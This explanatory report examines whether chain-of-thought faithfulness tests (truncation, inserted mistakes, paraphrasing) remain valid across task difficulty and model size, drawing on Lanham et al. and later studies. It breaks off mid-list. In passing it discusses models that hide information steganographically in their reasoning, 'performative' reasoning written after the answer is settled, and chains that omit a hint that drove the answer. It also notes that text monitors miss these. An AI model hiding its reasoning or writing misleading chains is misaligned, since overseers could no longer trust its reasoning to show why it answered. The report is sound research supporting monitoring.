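# Do truncation, mistake-insertion and paraphrase tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness stay valid as tasks get harder and models get larger?

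## What do the three tests do, and what do they assume?

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before it gives its final answer. A prompt as short as "Let's think step by step" can elicit one. Writing out the steps often improves the answer. People can also read the steps to try to learn why a model recommended a treatment, or whether it cheated on a programming task. This is only useful if the steps are related to how the model reached its answer.

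To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers cut it short, put a mistake in it, or reword it, and then see whether the final answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed all three tests, and versions of them are still in use in 2026. An answer can stay the same for several reasons, one of which is that the question was easy for the model. Whether the scores keep their meaning as tasks get harder and models get larger therefore depends on what each test measures.

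### Faithfulness and reliance

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the usual definition of faithfulness, which is that a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. An explanation that is convincing but doesn't reflect the model may be the worst thing the judge could get. They argue that people can't grade faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies the process it describes.

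Reliance is a narrower property than faithfulness. It is the extent to which the final answer depends on the written steps, and it is appealing because researchers can measure it by experiment. However, a chain of thought can have either property without the other.

A model can rely on a chain of thought that leaves out something important. For example, a prompt might mention that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The model might then write a chain that favours B without mentioning the professor, and answer B because of that chain. Changing the chain would change the answer, so reliance is high, but a reader of the chain would not learn about the professor. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, split faithfulness into three requirements. A chain is necessary if disturbing it changes the answer, sufficient if it contains enough information to determine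 the answer, and complete if the prompt adds nothing further about the answer once the chain is known. These requirements are logically independent, and the chain about B is necessary without being complete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, would object to calling the chain unfaithful on that ground alone, since any account in words has to compress what happens inside the model. The disagreement is partly about what "unfaithful" means, and on either usage, showing that the answer depends on the chain does not show that the chain mentions everything that mattered.

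In the opposite, more ordinary case, a person does a sum in her head and then correctly writes down her working. The written steps describe what she did, but her answer didn't depend on writing them.

Much of the literature reports reliance as faithfulness. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *The Reliance Hypothesis* that they measure faithfulness as reliance on the chain. This report distinguishes the two terms because most disputes about these tests are about whether a finding about reliance justifies a conclusion about faithfulness.

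### Cutting the chain short

Lanham and colleagues ran their tests on a 175-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on human feedback to be a helpful assistant, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30 per cent of the Huhulians, an invented people, own at least one television, and 24 per cent of those owners have four or more. The model has to work out what percentage of all Huhulians have four or more. The options range from 0.084 to 24 per cent, and the correct answer is D, 7.2 per cent.

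The model's chain for this question has four sentences. The first two repeat the question's figures of 30 per cent and 24 per cent. In the third, the model multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2 per cent, and in the fourth it names choice D. When a fixed follow-up prompt is used to request the single most likely answer, the model picks D. The researchers sampled 100 chains for every question and counted each sentence as one step. The chains had four steps on average, and 89 per cent had between three and six.

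In the truncation test, also called early answering, researchers cut short a finished chain of thought and have the model answer without writing any more reasoning. They give it the question with no chain, then with the first sentence, then with the first two, and so on, and compare each answer with the one it gave after the complete chain.

In the televisions example, the multiplication doesn't appear until the third sentence. If the model already picks D when given only the question, then writing out the multiplication did not cause the answer. If it picks 24 per cent until the third sentence is included and then switches to D, that sentence helped cause the answer. Lanham and colleagues read an answer that settles early as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, meaning reasoning that comes before the answer on the page but is written after the model has already settled on that answer internally.

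### Inserting a mistake

In the mistake-insertion test, the researchers replace one step of the original chain with a wrong one and discard everything after it. A second model, pretrained but not fine-tuned on human feedback, writes the mistake. It is given the question, one sentence of the original chain, and a few examples of sentences with errors added. The model under test then continues the chain from the mistake and gives a final answer.

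In the Huhulian example, the second model changed 24 per cent to 20 per cent. The tested model continued from this mistake and calculated that 20 per cent of 30 per cent is 6 per cent. None of the options was 6 per cent, so it chose C, 4.67 per cent. Its answer had changed from D to C, which counts as evidence that the model was not ignoring its chain. When the model continues from the inserted mistake and ends with a wrong answer, the outcome is called error propagation.

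An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the chain, or it may have gone back to the question, found that the figure was 24, and corrected the error. Correcting the error is hardly a sign that the model ignores what it has written, but both cases get the same score.

Lanham and colleagues wrongly describe their published example as a case where the model chose the option closest to its own result. The model's result was 6, and it chose 4.67, which is 1.33 away, when 7.2 is only 1.2 away. If it had chosen the nearest option, it would have given D again, and the test would have recorded no change even though the mistake had affected the calculation. The inserted mistakes also vary in quality. The researchers judged that at least 80 per cent of the generated sentences contained a plausible mistake, so up to 20 per cent may not have.

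### Rewording the chain

The paraphrase test checks whether a model's choice of words or punctuation carries useful information that no human reader could follow. Lanham and colleagues call this encoded reasoning, a form of steganography, which means hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking text. Both of the previous tests would show strong reliance in this case, because the answer would depend heavily on the chain, but the steps as people read them would explain little.

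To test for this, the researchers have a language model reword the first part of the chain, with instructions to convey "exactly the same information". For the televisions, the second sentence might become "Among Huhulians with a television, 24 per cent have at least four" (an invented example; the published one is about light and sound). The tested model then writes the remaining steps and answers. The rewording model isn't shown the question, which removes any incentive to steer the text towards the right answer. The researchers also avoided rewording whole chains, because the last steps nearly always state the answer, and a faithful rewording of "the correct answer is choice D" would trivially lead to D.

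For this test, they mainly compared accuracy after the reworded chain with accuracy after the original. If the gain from reasoning came from hidden signals in the wording, accuracy should fall after rewording. They also recorded how often the final answer stayed the same, using as a baseline how often two independently sampled chains lead to the same answer.

Paraphrasing reverses the scoring. When researchers truncate a chain or insert a mistake, a changed answer counts in favour of faithfulness, because the steps evidently mattered. When they reword the chain, a changed answer counts against faithfulness, because the content is supposed to be the same. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) restate this rule in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. The paraphrasing rule holds only if the rewording preserves the content.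 Resck and colleagues found that their paraphrases altered the chains substantially, so they treated paraphrasing as a kind of corruption and counted a changed answer as evidence of reliance on the chain. "Paraphrasing" scores from different papers can therefore have opposite meanings.

### From a curve to a single number

A truncation test plots the agreement rate against the share of the chain that the model received. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the model gave the same answer as it did with the complete chain, and the change rate is one minus the agreement rate. A curve that stays near 100 per cent throughout means that the answers were determined before the reasoning, while one that starts low and rises late means that they were determined in the last steps.

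To compare tasks, Lanham and colleagues reduce each curve to the area between it and the horizontal line at 100 per cent, called the area over the curve (AOC). A higher AOC means the model relies more on its chain of thought. They do not state how they computed the area. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper from the same group, uses a trapezoidal sum, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas of the resulting strips.

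An invented task shows the calculation. Every chain has four steps, so there are five points, a quarter of the chain apart.

| Steps kept | Share of chain | Agreement with the full-chain answer | Gap to 100 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 70% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

Each strip has a width of 0.25 and a height equal to the average of the gaps at its two ends. The first strip's area is 0.25 × (0.60 + 0.50)/2 = 0.1375. The other three are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.0125, so the AOC is 0.30. If the model had given its final answer from the start on every question, all the gaps would be zero and so would the AOC. If it had never given that answer before the fourth step, the AOC would be 0.875. This is the maximum for a four-step chain under this rule, which cannot reach 1 because the gap at the end of the last strip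 is always zero.

A task's chains vary in length, so Lanham and colleagues compute an AOC for each length and weight it by the fraction of chains of that length. If 60 per cent of a task's chains had four steps and an AOC of 0.30, and the other 40 per cent had five steps and an AOC of 0.20, the task would score 0.26. They summarise mistake insertion in the same way, with the share of the chain before the mistake on the horizontal axis.

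These tests take a lot of computation. Inserting a mistake at every step of 100 four-step chains requires 400 mistaken sentences and 400 new continuations for a single question. To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a quicker substitute, which measures how often the answer differs between answering with the chain and without it. This is the truncation test run only with the whole chain removed. In the invented task, the answer changes in 60 per cent of cases.

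They justified the substitute on the grounds that it needs less computation and predicts the results of the fuller tests well, including the order in which AOC ranks the tasks. The AOC values behind that ranking come from the 175-billion-parameter model, so using the substitute at other sizes assumes that the relation holds there too. The substitute also ignores the shape of the curve. Suppose again that 60 per cent of answers differ without the chain. The AOC is 0.075 if all of those answers switch to the full-chain answer after the first of four steps, but 0.525 if they all switch only after the last.

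Later studies often record probabilities instead of changed answers. Sun and colleagues subtract the probability of the model's original answer after the chain is corrupted from its probability before. Resck and colleagues mainly use the drop in that answer's log probability. If the original answer's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and it is still the most likely answer, it doesn't count as a changed answer, but the difference in probability is 0.4. These finer scores measure the effects of the same interventions, but they are not on the same scale as an AOC from 2023.

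### What the inference rests on

All three tests assume that if a model's answer does not depend on its written steps, there is reason to doubt that the steps explain how the model reached it. The paraphrase test also assumes that the answer should depend on what the steps mean to a human reader rather than on their incidental wording.

Lanham and colleagues describe their tests as layers of defence, each of which can rule out one kind of failure but cannot establish that a chain is faithful. They also concede that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, and that reasoning which is not post-hoc can still be unfaithful. In the televisions problem, for example, a model might multiply 0.24 by 0.3 internally before it writes a word, and then write down exactly that multiplication. Truncation would show no reliance on the chain, even though the chain accurately describes the calculation. A low score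 therefore removes one reason to trust the chain, but does not show that the chain is false.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, go further and deny that such tests measure faithfulness. They argue that the tests only compare outputs with outputs and so measure self-consistency, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They seem right that it isn't sufficient. But passing these particular tests isn't necessary either, since the model that multiplied without relying on its written steps would fail them even though its chain was accurate.

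Lanham and colleagues also could not check the tests' verdicts, because they had no independent way to find out how the model reached its answers. They name this as a key limitation. It meant they could not tell whether their list of possible failures was complete, or how much weight to give each test relative to the others. They add that models without fine-tuning on human feedback might depend more on their own written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) try to get closer to the model's internals. They erase the information in a reasoning step from the model's parameters and see whether its prediction changes. This is useful, but they still infer the model's process from a change in its answer.

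Parcalabescu and Frank's second objection relates more directly to task difficulty. They point out that corrupting the chain is informative only if the model needs the chain to answer correctly. If the model can answer from the question alone, ignoring a mistake may show only that it relied on the question rather than the corrupted text.

Whether a model needs the chain depends on the model as much as on the task. Model-relative difficulty is how hard a task is for a given model, as opposed to how hard people find it or how many steps it takes. One model might get the television question wrong unless it can write out the multiplication, while another might answer correctly without writing it out. The simplest indicator of model-relative difficulty is direct accuracy, the model's accuracy when it must answer without writing any reasoning.

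Direct accuracy differs from the change rate, though the same no-chain run can be used to calculate both. Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right with a chain and 60 without one. If the chain corrected 20 answers and spoiled 20 others, at least 40 answers changed but accuracy stayed the same. So many answers can change only because the model makes many errors. When accuracy is near 100 per cent in both conditions, nearly every answer is correct both times, so a ceiling effect confines the change rate to a narrow range near zero, whatever the model does with its chain.

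## Why do truncation scores fall towards zero on easy tasks?

When Lanham and colleagues ran the truncation test on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, the scores differed by a factor of about twenty, although the model and the procedure stayed the same. The AOC was 0.44 on AQuA, the set of algebra word problems that includes the television question, and 0.02 on ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. The figures describe a model from 2023, so the pattern matters more now than the values. In order of direct accuracy, the results were:

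| Task | Content | Direct accuracy | Accuracy with chain | AOC, truncation | AOC, inserted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from a civil service exam | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA | Facts that people often get wrong | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
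| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder grade-school science | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy | Grade-school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The truncation score falls as direct accuracy rises, with a correlation of −0.94. Only TruthfulQA is out of order, by 0.01.

Lanham and colleagues compared the AOC with the accuracy gained by reasoning and reported "little correlation". On LogiQA the chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the AOC was the second highest. On HellaSwag the chain lowered accuracy by almost five points, but the AOC was higher than on four sets where reasoning helped. They concluded that a chain may be faithful even when it doesn't improve performance. Their figures do give a correlation of 0.72 between AOC and accuracy gain, but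 it drops to −0.10 without AQuA. Leaving out AQuA hardly changes the correlation between AOC and direct accuracy.

They offered two explanations for the high scores on AQuA and LogiQA. The model might rely on its chain of thought because it does badly on these questions without one. Alternatively, both sets involve logical reasoning, where it may be clearer that the answer should follow from the stated steps. They also built a task whose difficulty they could control, because the eight sets differ in subject, wording and number of options, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

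### Harder and easier versions of the same task

Lanham and colleagues gave models of several sizes addition problems and compared their answers with and without a chain of thought. Each problem had 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, either all two-digit or all three-digit, and the model had to give the total as an integer instead of choosing from a list. The comparison left out the two smallest models because they didn't reliably produce an integer. At every remaining size, the two answers agreed more often on the easier sums. Agreement on a given kind of sum also rose with model size.

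The subject and format are constant here, so the difference between logical and other questions can't explain the result. But a sum with more numbers also takes more steps, so the experiment doesn't separate difficulty from the length of the calculation.

Resck and colleagues avoided that problem by asking four models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the same questions in eight languages. Models have seen far less text in Yoruba than in English, so a question can be harder for a model in Yoruba even though the steps to the answer are the same. On knowledge questions, in subjects such as clinical medicine and world religions, they replaced one word of the chain of thought with its antonym. This shifted the probability of 4 per cent of the answers in English and 35 per cent in Yoruba. They found no such trend on mathematics and logic questions, which fits their hypothesis that a model must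 work these out in any language.

Truncation was the exception. When Resck and colleagues kept only the first third of the chain, they found no clear rise in reliance on the chain for knowledge questions, and the opposite trend for mathematics and logic, where models relied on it less in the languages they knew less well. Differences in chain length did not explain this. The comparison is imperfect, since only 35 per cent of the Yoruba responses were usable, against 97 per cent in English. Even so, we can't assume that a harder question always gives a higher truncation score. The claim that easy questions push scores towards zero is better supported, because part of the effect is arithmetic.

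### How accuracy limits the change rate

Lanham and colleagues don't calculate this limit, but it follows from the accuracies in their table. Let *a* be the model's direct accuracy and *b* its accuracy with the complete chain, both as fractions. The model is wrong on 1 − *a* of the questions without a chain and on 1 − *b* with one. The share it gets wrong in at least one condition is therefore at most (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*), or 2 − *a* − *b*, and is smaller if the two sets of errors overlap. On the remaining questions both answers are right, and since each question has only one right answer, they are the same. The change rate therefore can't exceed 2 − *a* − *b*.

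On ARC Easy, both accuracies are 0.96, so both answers are right on at least 92 per cent of questions and the change rate is at most 0.08, however much the model depends on its chain. On AQuA, the accuracies are 0.28 and 0.43. These add up to less than 1, so the model might not get any question right both times, and accuracy sets no limit on the change rate. For the sets in between, the limit is 0.61 on MMLU, 0.34 on OpenBookQA and 0.22 on ARC Challenge. One could divide each score by its limit, but that creates other problems.

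The change rate also can't be lower than the difference between *a* and *b*, because accuracy can't move from one to the other unless at least that share of the answers changes. The rate must be at least 0.15 on AQuA, and could be anything from 0.01 to 1 on LogiQA. The accuracy gain predicts the score so poorly because it determines only the minimum.

If a model always answers correctly with its chain, *b* is 1 and the two limits meet at 1 − *a*. Suppose a model gets every sum right when it writes out the working. Without working, it gets 95 per cent of two-number sums right and 10 per cent of sixteen-number sums. The change rates must then be 5 per cent and 90 per cent, which are the model's error rates without a chain, so comparing the answers adds no further information. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness? (2026)* uses this version of the test and calls a changed answer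 faithful, but acknowledges that the test shows whether the reasoning was necessary, not whether it was "causally influential". The paper also warns that asking for only the answer may change how the model processes the question.

Easy tasks also leave little room for reasoning to improve accuracy. In *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question without a chain of thought and sorted the questions into five levels by how often the models were right. A chain added little accuracy or even reduced it on the easiest levels, but helped considerably on the hardest. Part of this follows from the sorting, because a chain can add less than 20 percentage points on questions that models already get right more than 80 per cent of the time.

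The calculation compares the complete chain with no chain, whereas the AOC also includes all the points in between. If agreement with the final answer never drops below its level with no chain, the gap is largest at the start and the AOC can't exceed 2 − *a* − *b* either. This isn't guaranteed, because half a chain may mislead a model that would have done better with none. For example, if a chain has two steps, and 8 per cent of answers differ from the final answer with no chain but 30 per cent differ after the first step, the AOC is 0.17, about twice the limit.

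High accuracy limits how many answers can change, but this limit does not explain all of the low scores. Lanham and colleagues report that the chain changed fewer than 10 per cent of answers on each of the three sets with the lowest AOC. That was close to inevitable on ARC Easy, but on OpenBookQA the model's accuracy would have allowed 34 per cent of answers to change. If the errors with and without a chain had been independent, the model would have been wrong at least once on about 31 per cent of the questions there. Since so few answers changed, the model must often have given the same wrong answer with and without the chain, which is evidence that it relied little on the chain for those questions.

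### Reading the answer before the model writes it

A truncation test shows what a model answers when its reasoning is interrupted, but not whether it was already heading for that answer while it reasoned undisturbed. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the answer inside the model as well as in its text. Their main experiments used DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), both of which write long chains of thought before answering. They tested the models on two sets of four-option questions. Most questions in MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, need recall more than multi-step reasoning. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions that require graduate-level knowledge of biology, chemistry or physics.

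At many points along each chain, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe, which is a small classifier, read the model's activations, the internal values that the network computes as it processes text. The researchers trained it to predict the answer that the model would eventually give, whether or not that answer was correct.
- Forced answering is their name for the truncation test.
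- A text monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial chain and either predicted the final answer or replied "N/A". Its instructions told it to go by the text and not to solve the question itself.

The probe had to combine information from the whole text so far. On MMLU-Redux with DeepSeek-R1, it predicted the final answer with 88 per cent accuracy, averaged over all positions, while a simpler probe that read a single position reached 32 per cent. To check that the probe wasn't solving the questions itself, Boppana and colleagues trained another on random labels, and it did no better than chance.

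On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the chain, and the monitor matched them only later. The researchers call this performative reasoning, meaning that the model keeps writing as if it were undecided after it has become confident of its answer. On a question about what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe assigned a probability of more than 90 per cent to one option before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through the four options three times while the probe's prediction stayed the same. On GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

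They measured the contrast by comparing how fast each method gained accuracy along the chain. A value near zero means the probe or the forced answer improved at about the same rate as the monitor.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
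| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very large for DeepSeek-R1 but only about twofold for GPT-OSS. The GPT-OSS figures are also less reliable, because GPT-OSS's chains have fewer steps and the probe, trained only on MMLU-Redux, was less accurate on GPQA-Diamond for GPT-OSS (51 per cent) than for DeepSeek-R1 (68 per cent).

This measure also has a ceiling problem. A probe that is accurate from the first sentence has little room to improve, while a monitor that must reply "N/A" until the text favours an option has nearly all of its improvement ahead of it. Easy questions will therefore produce a large difference between the two almost automatically. The early agreement between the probe and the forced answers is stronger evidence. The probe is applied to the uninterrupted chain, so the early answer is not just a product of cutting the text.

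Even on the easier set, the model expressed doubt more often when it was less certain internally, so the text was not all performative. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 chains, the probe was at least 90 per cent confident from beginning to end. These chains had 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations or reversals per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Some of the text was also unnecessary on the hard questions. On GPQA-Diamond, Boppana and colleagues could stop DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 80 per cent confident and keep 97 per cent of its original performance with half the tokens.

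They also found a case that doesn't meet the condition for extending the accuracy limit to the AOC. In two smaller models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the chain, so a truncation curve can fall before it rises. The researchers suggest that the models may have relied too heavily on whatever calculation was in progress at the cut.

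Whether a model can answer directly seems a better guide than the type of question to whether its chain of thought matters. Boppana and colleagues think reasoning on MMLU is more performative because the questions mainly require recall, but that can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning can help with recall too. *Thinking to Recall (2026)* studied simple factual questions, including a set in which 903 of 1,000 needed only one step, and found gains from reasoning that did not depend mainly on breaking a problem into parts. If a model can retrieve a fact only after writing about the subject, the chain matters even though the question is pure recall.

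### Resampling the chain instead of cutting it

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step without editing any text or demanding an early answer. They had the model continue 50 times from the end of each step in a finished chain and measured the share of continuations that reached the original answer. They call a step consequential if, allowing for sampling noise, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that it changes this share by more than ten percentage points. In one geometry problem, a step expressing doubt about a point's coordinates raised the share from about 52 to about 94 per cent. A similar-sounding step 85 steps earlier, expressing doubt about the model's setup of the problem, had no effect.

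The main dataset has 30 problems from each of six mathematics question sets. Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each answered every problem ten times with extended thinking mode switched off. Almost every response to the harder AIME competition problems had at least one consequential step. Responses to the easier sets, GSM8K and MATH500, were less likely to have one.

This agrees with the truncation results but is a different finding, because a truncation test makes the model answer with whatever reasoning it has received, while this experiment lets it write the rest. Even if 49 of 50 continuations from the first step reach the same answer, the model may need to work through the problem in writing each time to get there. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression correctly from any point in its chain. A step that works out part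 of the expression may be logically necessary but have no measured effect, because the model would have worked that part out anyway.

Scores here also have a ceiling, but it is set by accuracy with a chain rather than direct accuracy. If 95 per cent of continuations already reach the answer, no step can add another ten points. Du and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that reasoning on easier datasets is "largely superfluous". Their results show that individual steps on those datasets rarely change the model's final answer, which would also be true of a model that needed every step and always wrote it.

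### Three explanations for the same low score

If a model gives the correct answer with no chain of thought, with half of it and with all of it, the truncation score is zero. This score could have at least three causes.

A truncation score near zero may mean that the model ignored its chain. Li and colleagues looked for signs of this by checking 50 of Llama 3.1 8B's chains and their answers by hand on each of six datasets. The model gave a right answer after a wrong chain in 17 of the 50 cases on ProntoQA and 7 of the 50 on ProofWriter, which both test logical reasoning, and in at most one case on each of the other datasets. They attribute these mismatches to the model using information in the question that was missing from the chain.

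The model may instead have done the same computation twice, once internally and once in writing, as in the earlier example of the television question. In that case the chain is accurate, even though the model didn't need it to reach the answer.

Or the model may have known the answer and honestly explained it. Asked which language most people in Paris speak, it could recall "French" and then write that Paris is in France, where most people speak French. This explanation is true and relevant, and it justifies the answer. But the model recalled the answer rather than deducing it from geography, so it would be a mistake to read the explanation as a record of how the model reached the answer.

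Probes don't distinguish these cases either. They can show that the answer was available early, but not what process produced it.

The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that low scores are weak evidence of deception. When a question is very easy, the model's actual reasoning may produce both the chain and the answer, so the answer doesn't need to depend on the chain. The essay gives the example of a person asked to name the language of Paris. A machine takes over her voice and makes her say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then releases her just before the last word. If she says "French", she is telling the truth, but these tests would classify her as unfaithful. The example fits mistake insertion best. Truncation would only cut off her explanation, and she would still say "French".

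The argument is convincing, though limited in scope. The essay's author doesn't claim that chains are always faithful, and expects unfaithful ones where training discourages a model from revealing its reasoning. The term "performative" need not imply an intention to mislead either. Boppana and colleagues point out that training mainly rewards correct answers, so it does little to discourage a model from writing too much or revealing its conclusion late. *FaithCoT-Bench (2025)*, which assesses the faithfulness of individual chains, found higher rates of unfaithfulness on very easy and very hard problems. But the rate on easy LogiQA questions was only 18 per cent, far lower than one would expect if every chain the model didn't need were unfaithful.

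But people who monitor a model need to know what determined its answer, as well as whether it is being deceptive. A low score would also appear if the cause were something that the chain left out. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, with its thinking mode on, 100 accounts of personal conflicts and asked whether each writer was in the wrong. Then they asked again after adding a sentence saying that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong. The share of answers that agreed with the expert rose from 37 to 95 per cent, while the share of responses with any consequential step fell from 58 to 15 per cent. The hint had made the answers as predictable as answers to easy questions, and the reasoning seemed to have just as little effect on them.

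Reading the chain more carefully may not help much. Du and colleagues also asked language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text alone, and even the best model scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. A low truncation score is therefore not evidence that a model is hiding something, but a monitor still can't rely on the chain to show why the model gave its answer. For such cases, Boppana and colleagues propose monitoring the model's activations as well as its text.

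## What distorts the scores when a task is too hard for the model?

When a task is far too hard, the model guesses nearly every answer. The change rate then depends on how the model guesses, and can be very high or very low for reasons unrelated to the chain. On an easy task, by contrast, the change rate is close to zero because the model gets nearly every answer right with or without a chain.

### Random guesses and favourite letters

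Suppose two models face four-option questions, know none of the answers, and don't use their chains of thought. One picks an option at random every time, so its answers with and without a chain differ 75 per cent of the time and it looks highly reliant on its reasoning. The other always picks (A), so its answer never changes and it looks as though it ignores its reasoning completely. If the correct options are spread evenly over the letters, both models are right 25 per cent of the time.

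The full truncation test has the same problem. For the random guesser, the gap between the curve and 100 per cent is 0.75 at every point before the end of the chain. With four-step chains, the AOC is 0.75 × 0.875, or 0.66, well above the highest score Lanham and colleagues measured on any task (0.44, on AQuA).

Many guessing models will have a change rate between 0 and 75 per cent. If a model picks each letter with a fixed probability, the chance that two of its answers match is the sum of the squares of those probabilities. For example, a model that picks (A) 70 per cent of the time and each of the other three letters 10 per cent of the time gives matching answers 52 per cent of the time, so its change rate is 48 per cent. The rate can also go above 75 per cent, because writing a chain may alter which letter the model prefers. A model that always picks (A) when it answers directly and (B)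 after writing some text changes every answer.

In practice, a guess may not be random in this sense. A model might give four options almost equal probabilities, so that any small change in the text before the answer changes which one it picks. Its answer would then depend on the text but not on what the text means. Or the model might guess while writing the chain, end with "the correct answer is choice C", and then answer C. The answer then relies on the chain, so a high score is correct. But the model may have built its argument for C around a guess, so high reliance is a poor reason to trust that argument.

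An uncertain answer changes more easily in a truncation test, which makes it look more faithful, but other measures can score uncertain answers as less faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) scores an answer as less faithful if it depends on steps that, judged by their meaning, shouldn't support it. Less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain on every dataset and model (Spearman correlations of 0.33 to 0.80), but faithfulness had no consistent link with correctness.

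### Could guessing explain the score on LogiQA?

Of the eight question sets, LogiQA has the most suspect score. Its AOC was the second highest, at 0.26, although the model's accuracy was 42 per cent without a chain and 43 per cent with one. The chain may still have mattered, since reasoning could change many answers but make about as many wrong as it makes right, but guessing would produce the same pattern.

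Suppose the model knows some of the answers, guesses the others at random from four options, and does not use its chain. To be right 42 per cent of the time, it must know about 23 per cent of the answers and guess the other 77. Three quarters of the guesses change between attempts, so the change rate is 58 per cent. With four-step chains, the AOC is 0.51.

That is about twice the measured score, so random guessing is more than enough to explain it. Assuming less guessing gives an almost exact fit. A model that knew 32 per cent of the answers, guessed 40 per cent and gave the same wrong answer every time to the remaining 28 per cent would have an accuracy of 42 per cent and an AOC of 0.26, again without using its chain.

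The AOC and the two accuracies are compatible with both heavy use of the chain and no use at all, so this calculation doesn't show that the model was guessing. To tell these apart, we would need to know how often the answer changes when the chain stays the same. Lanham and colleagues plotted such a baseline for paraphrasing, but they didn't subtract one from their truncation scores. Until someone does, LogiQA is weak evidence that a chain can matter without improving accuracy.

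### The model in the middle

Guessing matters even more when researchers compare models of different sizes, because the smallest models may be guessing on most tasks. Lanham and colleagues compared models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters on the same eight sets, measuring how often a model's answer with a complete chain differed from its answer with none. They expected larger models to rely less on their reasoning, because a model that can confidently predict the answer without a chain has less need for one.

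On seven of the eight sets, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one, and on most sets the change rate fell steadily between those sizes. This trend didn't extend to the smaller models. On six sets, the 13-billion model changed its answer more often than any other model. The exceptions were AQuA and LogiQA, the two sets with the lowest direct accuracy. Plotted against model size, the agreement rate typically forms a V with its lowest point at 13 billion.

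Lanham and colleagues give a different explanation for each side of the V. They suspect that models below 13 billion parameters are not yet capable enough to use a chain of thought, noting that these models gained little or no accuracy from one. On four of the eight sets, the model size with the largest accuracy gain also had the highest change rate. Above 13 billion parameters, they think that models increasingly don't need the chain. They conclude that a model seems to reason faithfully on a task only if it is capable enough to use a chain but not so capable that it can do without one, and suggest that people who need faithful explanations might choose a less capable model.

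The explanation for the smaller models is incomplete. A model that can't use its chain of thought may still change its answer 75 per cent of the time if it guesses at random among four options. The agreement rate is high only if the model keeps giving the same answer, and the explanation doesn't cover why a model that doesn't know the answer would do that. One possible reason is a bias towards a particular answer letter.

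The scores are also hard to interpret on the other side of the V, where they fall as models get larger. Soon after the paper appeared, a reader objected in an online discussion that task performance was a confounding variable. Larger models are more accurate, and higher accuracy without a chain leaves fewer answers that a chain could change, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. One of the researchers agreed that the results didn't clearly show that faithfulness falls with size. He thought they showed only less positive evidence of faithfulness in larger models, partly for predictable reasons to do with the measure. Another participant suggested comparing models of different sizes at the same level of performance. The researcher replied that in most safety-related contexts people care about size only as a stand-in for the best performance they can get. That is a fair point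 about what matters in practice, but it doesn't explain why the scores fell.

### Repeating the experiment with public models

Lanham and colleagues' models were proprietary, so nobody outside the company could check them for favourite letters. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size experiment on the same eight question sets with three families of publicly available models:

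- Llama 2, in its chat version, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Its developers had fine-tuned it on human feedback, as Lanham and colleagues' models had been.
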